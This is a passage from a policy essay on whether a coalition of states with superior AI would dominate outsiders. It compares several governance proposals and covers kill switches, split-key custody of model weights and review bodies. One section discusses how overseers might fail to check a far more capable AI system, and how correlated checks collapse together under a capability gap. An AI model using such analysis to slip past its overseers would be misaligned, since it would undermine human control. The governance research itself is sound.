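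Outsiders can also threaten a boycott, but the threat is weak unless they combine. Suppose, using invented figures, that forty countries each raise 200 million euros a year from a tax on the club's AI services. The club threatens to cut off one of them unless it drops the tax, expecting the others to follow, which would be worth 8 billion a year to the club's companies. If only the threatened country stops buying, the club loses 500 million in annual profit and may accept that loss for the sake of the 8 billion. If all forty stop, it loses 20 billion, which is more than it hoped to gain.

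While the club's models are only slightly better than the alternatives, a boycott might cost each country 100 million a year, which is less than the 200 million tax it is defending. Suppose the models improve until doing without them costs each country 3 billion. A boycott would still cost the club 20 billion, as before, but the club knows that no finance minister would want to lose 3 billion to save 200 million. The threat fails because nobody believes it.

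Workers in a long strike face the same problem and deal with it partly through a strike fund. Countries outside the club could keep spare computing capacity and a common model in reserve, and compensate whichever of them the club singled out. They might also accept losses larger than the tax because their independence was at stake. But the reserve would have to grow as they became more dependent on the club, and the richest outsiders, who could best afford it, would often be those the club was most willing to admit.

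Outsiders may have more leverage from resources that don't depend on AI. A club still needs minerals, electricity, factories and places to put its machines, and countries without advanced models of their own can be important suppliers of these. They lose this leverage if the club finds substitutes or other suppliers, and better AI could speed up the search. Nuclear deterrence is more robust in one respect, because a state with the smaller arsenal can still deter the club if it can do enough damage. But deterrence would fail if the club could find and disable the weapons before anyone launched them, and a nuclear threat is hardly credible in a smaller dispute, such as one about taxes.

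A coalition of weak states can restrain a much stronger club only if it meets three fairly demanding conditions. Its members must control something the club cannot soon replace, they must be able to bear withholding it for longer than the club can bear going without it, and the club must be unable to buy off enough of them to break the coalition.

### Can overseers check what they cannot evaluate?

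Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and the people they govern have roughly similar minds. People can hold rulers to account because they can follow their reasons and judge the results. Rost asks what would happen if the ruler were a superintelligent AI system with authority over a limited range of matters. Rost writes about a governing AI rather than a group of states, but outsiders dealing with a club that has much better AI might face a milder form of the same problem.

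He sets six conditions for such authority: legitimacy, accountability, the possibility of correcting or shutting down the system, non-domination, limited scope, and the ability to withstand shocks. A proposal that fails any one of them is inadequate. He finds structural failures on four. Better design might fix the failures on scope and withstanding shocks. He thinks the other two need new political theory, because citizens could not follow the system's reasons and could not escape domination by something permanently more capable than they are.

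Ordinary differences in expertise are less serious. For example, most members of parliament know far less about interest rates than the central bank's economists do, but they can hire other economists, notice when prices rise, and change or revoke the bank's mandate. Rost says the relationship may be reversed with a radically superior system, since the system understands its supposed supervisors far better than they understand it.

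A club's overseers would struggle to check claims that only the club's AI systems could establish, though its ministers' motives would be no harder to understand than those of other politicians. For example, the club might refuse to supply a country with a model, saying its own tests show that the model would help terrorists there make a virus. If the country appealed, overseers with only weaker systems and a few biologists might not be able to tell whether the club was right.

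Examiners may not need to repeat the work, because verifying a result often takes much less skill than finding it. An examiner who could never have discovered a software flaw may be able to confirm it in an afternoon by running the attack. Rost also cites evidence that weaker supervisors can partially oversee stronger models. But a claim that a system is safe, or that no milder measure would work, is much harder to confirm this way than a claim that a particular flaw exists.

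The overseers can also look for patterns in the club's decisions. Suppose the club refused fifty applications on safety grounds last year, and a fifth of all applicants had recently quarrelled with it. If the quarrels had nothing to do with the refusals, about ten of the fifty refusals should have gone to those countries. If thirty did, the club would need to explain why, and the overseers could see this without understanding the safety tests. There might be an innocent explanation, such as that quarrelsome governments tend to have worse security. This resembles the philosopher Joseph Raz's view, which Rost discusses, that people can assess an authority by its record even if they cannot follow its reasoning. Rost warns that this method works only while people can judge the results independently.

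That condition fails when abuse leaves no trace that the overseers can recognise. Everyone in Europe noticed when Fable 5 disappeared, but the club might escape notice if it supplied outsiders with a version that made slightly worse recommendations, or read a trade minister's messages without leaving evidence. Overseers who ran the club's models on their own computers would have particular reason to worry about this.

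Rost adds that checks which work independently under ordinary conditions begin to fail together under a radical gap, because they all depend on the same ability to understand what is going on. Suppose a court, a team of auditors and the press each miss one abuse in five. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss the same abuse is 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent. If they all rely on the same technical report, and that report omits one abuse in five, the chance is at least 20 per cent.

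Outsiders can reduce the danger by keeping some checks that require little technical understanding. Rost requires that the power to override or shut down a system should not depend on abilities that the overseers lack. For a club, this favours letting outsiders refuse something simple, such as a necessary supply, over requiring them to prove a complicated accusation first. Such a refusal would work even if they didn't understand the club's models, though they would sometimes use it mistakenly.

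### The remaining checks under a growing gap

Shared public reasons restrain a club only if people can see what it has done and the club cares what they think. They could therefore work quite well against an open embargo but very poorly against secret interference. A club that no longer needed foreign customers or allies could also ignore its unpopularity. Bohman's distributed publics have another weakness because they depend on the internet. People who increasingly use the club's systems to search, translate and summarise might find it difficult to organise against the club without those systems.

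Deudney's mutual restraint depends on mutual vulnerability. Two states that can destroy each other have good reason to bind themselves, but a state that can harm its neighbours at little risk to itself may prefer to bind only them. AI risk is partly mutual, because a careless project in a small country might produce a system that harms the club's members too. This gives the members a reason to want rules for everyone, but much less reason to accept rules for themselves if they believe they could stop the small country's project.

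Wood's global state faces a similar difficulty. If the leading states kept their best AI systems, the global state would be weaker than some of the members it was meant to restrain, and they might ignore its judgments, as the United States ignored the one Nicaragua won against it. If they handed the systems over, the global state would be strong enough, but everyone else would have to control a government whose abilities far exceeded their own. Martí's republic would have the same problem with its central institutions, however much power it left to cities and countries.

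The gap also affects whether powerful states will agree to a check. A government that expects to lead for only three years may accept rules that will protect it when someone else is ahead. A government confident of leading for thirty years has little reason to, so outsiders would do better to bargain while the lead is still small or uncertain. They would also need a check that does not lapse as soon as the leading states stop wanting it. When the United States accepted the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice in 1946, it kept the right to leave with six months' notice.

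## Would the proposed designs for an AI club remove the domination?

A club can stop dominating outsiders in two ways. It can lose the ability to interfere with them at will, or they can gain control over how it uses that ability.

A promise never to withdraw a hospital's model without good reason does not remove the domination, because the club could still withdraw the model if it broke the promise. Letting the hospital run the model on its own computers limits the club's ability to do so.

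The powers described in earlier sections suggest seven limits:

1. Public rules set out when the club may deny access.
2. The club must give notice and reasons.
3. A body that the club cannot overrule reviews its decisions.
4. Outsiders have a share in those decisions.
5. Outsiders have an independent fallback, such as pooled computers or models they can download.
6. Several parties share custody of the most dangerous systems, so that none can use them alone.
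7. Any country that accepts the same terms can join, and the club's special powers expire on a fixed date.

Rules and requirements to give notice and reasons limit only how the club acts, while a fallback and shared custody limit what it is able to do. Review, votes and expiry dates give outsiders some control, provided the club can't ignore them.

### What each limit removes

Public rules mainly reduce intimidation. A finance minister who doesn't know what might annoy the club will avoid many policies. If the club publishes a short list of offences and taxes aren't on it, he can be bolder about taxes. The American government gave foreigners few such rules in the summer of 2026. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) counted two interventions in five weeks to restrict or delay access to frontier models, and Fortune (2026) reported that the administration was intervening with few rules and little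 transparency.

But whoever publishes a rule can usually withdraw it. The Biden administration published a chip export rule that, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), divided the world into close allies, which faced almost no restrictions; countries under arms embargoes, which already couldn't buy American chips; and a large group in between. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in the month it was due to take effect. Many countries in the middle group probably welcomed the repeal, but they had no more say in it than in the rule.

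The value of notice depends on how long a country needs to switch to a substitute. In the earlier example, moving a country's hospitals to another supplier took eight months and cost 2 billion euros. With thirty days' notice, that country could complain but would not have time to switch. With nine months' notice, it could switch in time, so the club could still impose the cost of moving but could no longer leave the hospitals without a working system. If the country had a fallback that could take over in two weeks, thirty days would be enough.

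The club's reasons for a decision are useful mainly because reviewers can test them. Outsiders should help choose the reviewers, and a ruling should take effect without the club's cooperation. For example, a suspension could lapse after seven days unless the reviewers confirmed it. Someone would still have to turn the model back on, so the club could ignore the ruling if all the machines were in its territory. But if an operator elsewhere held a copy that the ruling allowed it to run, the club could no longer prolong the suspension by doing nothing.

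Outsiders need a share in decisions large enough to change them. If cutting a country off takes two-thirds of the votes, outsiders can prevent it only by holding more than a third. Even then they are protected only as a group, since Kenya might vote with the club against Brazil. Under Pettit's tough-luck test, Brazil could regard one lost vote as bad luck, but not a long series of them if other countries never lost.

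A fallback that meets a country's needs removes most of the power that comes from being able to withdraw access. In *AI and a Case for European Confidence*, Finland's foreign minister, Valtonen, compares computing capacity to a reserve of essential supplies, though she admits that it can't be stored like grain, because machines age and need energy, networks and skilled people. She wants Europe to have enough to keep functioning when markets or politics change, and says this has nothing to do with racing for frontier AI. Countries can also pool their efforts. The think tank CFG describes a plan by France, Germany and the European Commission for a non-profit frontier AI initiative, intended to launch in early 2026.

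But a fallback does little against a state that can break into its computers. Shared custody could help with this. The holders could encrypt a model's weights and divide the key, so that nobody could run the model unless, say, six of nine holders agreed. If at least four of the nine were outsiders, the club could not use the model against them without at least one outsider's consent. This works only for systems that every holder knows about, because a member might secretly train another model or copy the weights once the holders had unlocked them.

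Shared control of an off switch can have the opposite effect if each holder can use it alone.

Open accession means that no country has to stay outside permanently, but it doesn't help much if the club writes the entry conditions and can change them, because applicants will then rearrange their policies to please it. Expiry dates are useful because the club loses its powers unless outsiders agree to renew them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 for an initial 25 years. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, and the states without nuclear weapons lost an occasion to demand progress on disarmament.

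### Coalitions built on the supply chain

Amodei's coalition of democracies would have hardly any of these limits. His essay contains no voting rule, no way for outsiders to appeal and no expiry date, and he doesn't say who would set the standards for joining.

He proposes better protection for Americans. He would let the government block the release of a dangerous model, but only because of four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. He would also require safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. He thinks anyone facing adverse action by the government should have access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government is allowed to use in that action.

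Amodei describes the coalition as an international version of his domestic policies, so he could extend these protections to foreigners without changing his principles. A country appealing against its exclusion could then examine the club's evidence with AI as good as the club's own. This would partly help overseers who couldn't otherwise evaluate the evidence.

Jordan Ryan criticises the coalition for different reasons in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026). He points out that a biological weapon or an uncontrolled system would threaten people whichever side their government was on. He says a closed group would struggle to verify compliance, because inspectors need access to the places where the risks are, not only to those where their governments are already trusted. It would also struggle for legitimacy, because countries expected to follow the rules would have had no part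 in writing them. Developing countries, which often have weak cyber defences and overstretched health systems, appear in Amodei's plan only as recipients of benefits.

Ryan's argument about verification is strong for biological laboratories but weaker for giant data centres, because a coalition that controls the chip supply could partly monitor them from outside. He concedes that verification is hard even with broad participation. In 2001, the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention after about a decade of work. He thinks this is a reason to start designing inspections early.

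He proposes a process in the UN General Assembly on verifying frontier AI, in which the most exposed states would have a central role in setting standards. Its designers would draw on arms-control experience, and the authority to restrict the most dangerous systems would belong to a body with wider legitimacy than any single coalition. This would give outsiders much more than Amodei's proposal does. But helping to write the rules in 2027 wouldn't protect a country from a decision the body made in 2035, so outsiders would also need a continuing say in how the body used its authority.

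*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) proposes a broader bargain. Members would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits, and coordinate to stop non-members from undermining the arrangement. The United States and its allies would form the core because they dominate the chip supply chain, but most states willing to accept the terms could join. Countries likely to receive benefits would have a leading part in deciding what those benefits should be. O'Keefe also wants formal procedures to restrain powerful members from acting alone.

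These are real improvements, though O'Keefe doesn't say what the procedures would be. Experts from a central organisation would inspect members, and members would also evaluate one another. A country that broke the rules would risk expulsion, and with it the loss of access to both frontier hardware and software. So joining would protect a country from being an outsider only as long as it wasn't expelled. Unless someone independent judged expulsion cases, members would have reason to stay on good terms with the states that controlled the supply chain.

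O'Keefe says that nobody yet knows how to design an international body trustworthy enough for states to let it regulate their AI industries directly. He would therefore leave most regulation to national governments. That is realistic, but it leaves the strongest governments with the powers that outsiders fear.

### Who would decide in an "Intelsat for AGI"?

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, sets out the most detailed voting rules. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can. MacAskill tentatively proposes that a coalition of democracies build it together. He calls the project "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that set up the first global satellite communications system.

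The proposed club would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Votes would depend on equity, of which the United States would hold 52 per cent and the other founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to all countries "in good standing", half of it divided equally and half by population. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent, but companies would have no votes.

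Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States, with 52 per cent of the votes, could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or whether a country was in good standing, would need two-thirds. The founders together would have 67 per cent (52 + 15), which is just enough. Outsiders would have at most 33 per cent, so they couldn't block the founders even if they bought every share on offer and voted together. They would have influence only when the founders disagreed.

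The non-members' 10 per cent may not carry votes. The draft treaty lists influence over decisions as an advantage of membership, while non-members in good standing receive a share of the profits. A seat on the board also requires more than 1 per cent of the investment. If 150 countries with 6 billion people were in good standing, Brazil, with about 210 million people, would get roughly 0.03 per cent from the half split equally and 0.18 per cent from the half split by population, or about 0.2 per cent in total.

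MacAskill's main proposal requires two-thirds of the founders, as well as two-thirds of the votes, for any major decision. His draft treaty mentions only the votes. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and only shares with votes counted, the United States would have 52 out of 77, or 67.5 per cent, and could take even major decisions without the other founders' agreement. The drafters could easily prevent this by adding the two-thirds-of-founders requirement to the treaty.

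The plan does limit American capacity in other ways. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. If technically feasible, each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. These measures protect the founders from an American seizure of the project, but not outsiders from the nine founders acting together.

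A country would be in good standing only if it had verifiably neither attacked a member nor tried to train a very large model without permission. In return, it could use the project's models over the internet and trade in AI products, and the project would promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. A country that lost its good standing would lose all of this, including the promise. Only members could buy frontier chips, so the countries most exposed to the project would also find it hardest to build a fallback. MacAskill admits that his choice of founders is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but thinks it may be the only feasible one.

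His strongest answer to the charge of domination is that the terms would be temporary. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) reports that the United States had 60.1 per cent of the votes in Intelsat under the interim agreements of 1964, with a guaranteed minimum of 50.5 per cent. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 per cent, and therefore some European votes. For some of these, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days without agreement, which was exactly the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan.

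The interim agreements also obliged the American government to convene negotiations, open to every party, on permanent ones. The agreements that took effect in 1973 capped any state's share of the weighted votes, including America's, at 40 per cent, and gave each country one vote in a separate assembly. So a dominant state has, at least once, signed a treaty that led to the loss of its majority within nine years.

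It did so partly because everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. As Forethought acknowledges, the United States may be less willing to make such a trade if its lead in AI grows. The proposed treaty would replace its interim terms within five years of developing AGI, or in 2045 if that came sooner. Outsiders might then be negotiating with founders whose lead was larger than ever. Outsiders would do better with a date that didn't depend on AGI, and with terms that automatically gave them more power if the negotiations failed.

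### A ban that would bind its makers

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the leading states stop building more powerful AI, rather than build it together. The United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent superintelligence, perhaps for decades. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation, and believe that superintelligence built under conditions like today's could kill everyone.

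The agreement would measure training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, a level that many models near the frontier in 2025 had already passed. Runs above 10²² FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Outside a monitored building, nobody could keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. People could go on using existing AI.

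These limits would also apply to the United States and China, so outsiders couldn't complain that the members had exempted themselves. Stopping the most powerful training would limit the leaders' capacity as well as their conduct, because it would keep them from getting much further ahead.

But the two states would still have a special position as the first members of an Executive Council governing the agreement. The council could add members, and Scher and colleagues expect it might include other states with significant power or leverage. They argue that requiring only a few parties to approve changes keeps the agreement flexible.

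The rules that Scher and colleagues propose would need to be flexible. The computing power needed for a given result has been falling by about two-thirds each year. If that continued for three years, a developer could do with one chip what now takes 27, and the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to less than one to have the same effect. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict AI research too. Someone would have to decide which research was dangerous and when to change the thresholds, and a small country would have little control over these decisions.

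States that didn't sign would be in a much weaker position. Article I would deny them AI chips and chipmaking equipment that could let them develop superintelligence without supervision. Parties would have to assist, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures to prevent its development in other countries. They would start with diplomacy and sanctions, but could escalate to disrupting a project in other ways. Scher and colleagues compare one outsider's superintelligence to a large nuclear war, so they are unwilling to let even one country opt out.

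Even if they are right about the danger, that danger doesn't clearly justify denying chips to a non-signatory that wants them for hospitals and would accept the same inspectors. The agreement could offer supervised chips to any country that accepted inspection, whether or not it joined. That would separate the safety requirement from membership, though countries might then have less reason to join.

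Article I also commits the parties to a process for resolving disputes, to avoid unnecessary protective actions against one another or anyone else. The process would protect a country only if that country could bring a case itself and the council had to accept the result.

### The September call

On 21 September 2026, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. It asks companies for mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. It asks UN members to explore an institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed" (quoted in Asianet Newsable, *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*, 2026).

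According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), 22 political leaders had endorsed the call, including those of Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list. The call isn't binding and doesn't set the thresholds or create the institution.

A body like this would probably dominate nobody, because it couldn't cut anyone off, but it also wouldn't remove any power that the leading states already have. Its most promising feature is that crossing a threshold would trigger a meeting, so outsiders wouldn't have to wait for the club to put the subject on the agenda. They would gain much more if the body could also review decisions to deny access. The call asks for scientific capacity and trusted evaluation in every region, which would help countries build a fallback.

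Two days later the Security Council discussed AI. AP's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reported that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, opposed constraining AI with a new global governance structure but said America wanted its partners to share in the benefits. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against forming cliques and recommended open-source models. The Chinese government has its own interest in promoting open models, but they would give outsiders a fallback.

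The table compares the five proposals from the standpoint of a country outside the core group.

| Limit | Amodei | O'Keefe | Forethought | Scher and colleagues | September call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public rules for denying access | Standards still to be written | Shared safety standards | Conditions for good standing | Denial of chips to non-parties | No power to deny access |
| Notice, reasons and review | None specified | Inspection, but no stated appeal | Two-thirds vote on good standing | Dispute process for parties | Independent testing of models |
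| Share in decisions | None | Recipients help design benefits | 10% of equity, perhaps without votes | US and China govern at first | To be negotiated |
| Independent fallback | Adversaries denied chips | Possible, if aid builds local capacity | Online access, but no frontier chips | Non-parties denied chips | Scientific capacity in all regions |
| Shared custody | None | None | Among the nine founders | Leaders stop building too | None |
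| Open accession | If they meet the standards | Most states that comply | By buying equity, unless voted out | Aims to include every state | Open to further endorsements |
| Expiry | None | None | Five years after AGI, or 2045 | When the danger ends | None |

As written, none of the five designs would remove the domination of outsiders. MIRI's agreement would do the most to limit what the leading states can build, while MacAskill's proposal would do the most to restrain the United States. But both would mainly protect their members, and outsiders would have little control over what the members do together.

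### Why sharing the benefits is not enough

All the designers who want a club expect it to share some benefits, but even a generous club can leave a country with more to lose each year if the club withdraws them. Suppose it gives a country free use of a medical model worth 300 million euros a year (the figures are invented). If the club withdrew the model in the first year, the country would lose about that much. Ten years later, the country has closed its old diagnostic centres and trained few new radiologists, so losing the model would cost it 3 billion.

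The gift may have saved many lives, but it has also made the club's threat ten times as large. A government that would have kept a tax worth 500 million in the first year might well give it up in the tenth.

Some advocates of sharing want it to discourage independence. The American think tank CNAS (2025) advised the US government to support access to useful AI applications, partly to reduce other countries' demand for "sovereign frontier compute", meaning their own computing capacity for frontier AI. This needn't be sinister, since a country that can buy good services cheaply may sensibly decide not to spend billions on data centres. But if the services also reduce its ability to manage without them, it becomes easier to dominate.

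But a poor country can't become independent without resources. If it had spent the 300 million a year on engineers and its own data centre, losing the club's favour might have cost it 200 million in the tenth year instead of 3 billion. The possible benefits O'Keefe lists include cash, help in building domestic capacity, and computing power dedicated to the recipient. Unlike subsidised access to someone else's model, these could increase the recipient's freedom. Cash is especially useful because a country can spend it on things the club didn't think of, though annual payments can also create dependence.

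O'Keefe points out that a country given chips and model weights might leave the agreement and use them to build something dangerous. He therefore wants benefits that empower countries but that they can't keep if they defect. However, a club that can take benefits back from defectors can also take them back from a country it unfairly calls a defector.

The conflict is less severe if the club sets different rules for different benefits. A country that quarrels with the club can keep a model that reads X-rays without much danger to anyone. It should be harder to leave with thousands of chips that could train a frontier system. Some researchers hope to build chips that can run models but block certain kinds of training. If these worked, a country could keep its machines after leaving. But if the club could also lock them remotely for any reason, the country would be as dependent as before, so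 an independent body would have to share control of the lock.

### The June suspension under different rules

Suppose the United States had belonged to a club with some of these limits when it imposed its 18-day controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026.

Thirty days' notice would have been the simplest way to change the outcome. Anthropic had a new filter and a settlement with the government within thirty days, so foreigners might never have lost access to Fable 5. But Anthropic might have taken longer under less pressure. And if the model really had enabled a cyber weapon, attackers could have used it for the whole month.

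A better rule might allow an immediate emergency suspension but require reasons within two days, and end the suspension after seven days unless independent reviewers agreed with it. The main technical dispute, whether weaker models could find the same flaws, was fairly easy to test. The reviewers could have tried the reported technique on those models and perhaps reached a view within the week. Access would have returned about eleven days earlier if they had decided against the American government, and if they had agreed with it, Europeans would at least have had a judgement from someone other than Washington.

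Public rules alone would have helped less. They might have forced the department to explain why it responded to a risk that concerned everyone with an order about nationality. But a government that can rewrite the rules overnight can usually also give a reason for doing so. Giving outsiders a vote would have mattered only if the club had taken away its members' power to act alone.

A fallback would have kept essential services running without restoring Fable 5. This would have been enough for most hospitals, particularly because the model was only three days old. It would have been less useful to a cyber defence team that needed Mythos 5's special abilities. Shared custody might have helped that team if a European operator had held a usable copy and the reviewers could have authorised the operator to keep running it. Open accession and benefit-sharing would have made little difference, since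 membership of Pax Silica did not help the British, and a club can withdraw a free model as quickly as one it sells.

Under MacAskill's plan, deploying a model is a major decision, so the American government would arguably have needed other members' votes to withdraw one. It could still have used its own export laws unless the treaty prevented this. Under MIRI's agreement, Fable 5 would probably never have existed.

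### What the limits would cost

Limits on a club slow it down, which would sometimes be dangerous. Forethought lists bureaucracy among the main drawbacks of an international project, because it might cause the project to fall behind a competitor or mismanage the technology. A UN-led version might also stall in the Security Council. Reviewing emergency decisions afterwards avoids much of the delay, but it doesn't help with decisions that have to be right when they are made, such as whether to train a system that might be impossible to control.

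Giving notice can be dangerous when a country is doing something reckless. If the club warned it that chip deliveries would stop in thirty days, the country could spend the month stockpiling chips or finishing the dangerous project. So the rules should require long notice before the club withdraws a model that a hospital uses, but little or none before it stops chip deliveries to a project that an inspector has found unsafe. The club would be tempted to describe many things as unsafe projects, which is another reason to have someone other than the club check whether they are.

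Sharing custody also creates more places from which a model could leak. Suppose nine states each held a complete copy of a dangerous model, and thieves had a 2 per cent chance per year of stealing any given copy. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one theft in a given year would be 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17 per cent. If each state instead held only part of a key and thieves needed six parts, the chance would fall to about five in a billion.

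The real risk would be higher, because one flaw might affect several states and the holders must put the key together to use the model. Dividing the key is still clearly safer than handing out copies, but it makes the model a poor fallback, because four holders could stop everyone else from using it by refusing to cooperate. A sensible club might divide the keys to its most dangerous systems and give outsiders complete copies of safer ones. But the best cyber defences may be too dangerous to copy, which would leave outsiders without an independent substitute for them.

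Inspections have a similar problem, since inspectors may learn secrets while checking that a country is obeying the rules. Scher and colleagues accept this as a drawback of their agreement.

The most serious worry is probably that giving outsiders power would give some of it to reckless governments. If 100 outside countries could each veto a decision to stop a dangerous project, and each had a 1 per cent chance of doing so for bad reasons, the chance of at least one bad veto would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. A club with that rule might rarely stop a dangerous project.

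The rule could let a majority of outsiders block a decision, instead of giving each one a veto, and exclude the country under suspicion from voting on its own case. A reckless government could not then protect itself alone, but it might still persuade friends to help, or trade votes with other governments that had something to hide. The reviewers could have the final say in such cases, if both sides had helped to choose them. Some justified decisions would still fail, and some countries would still lose access unfairly, but the club could no longer settle every case in its own favour.
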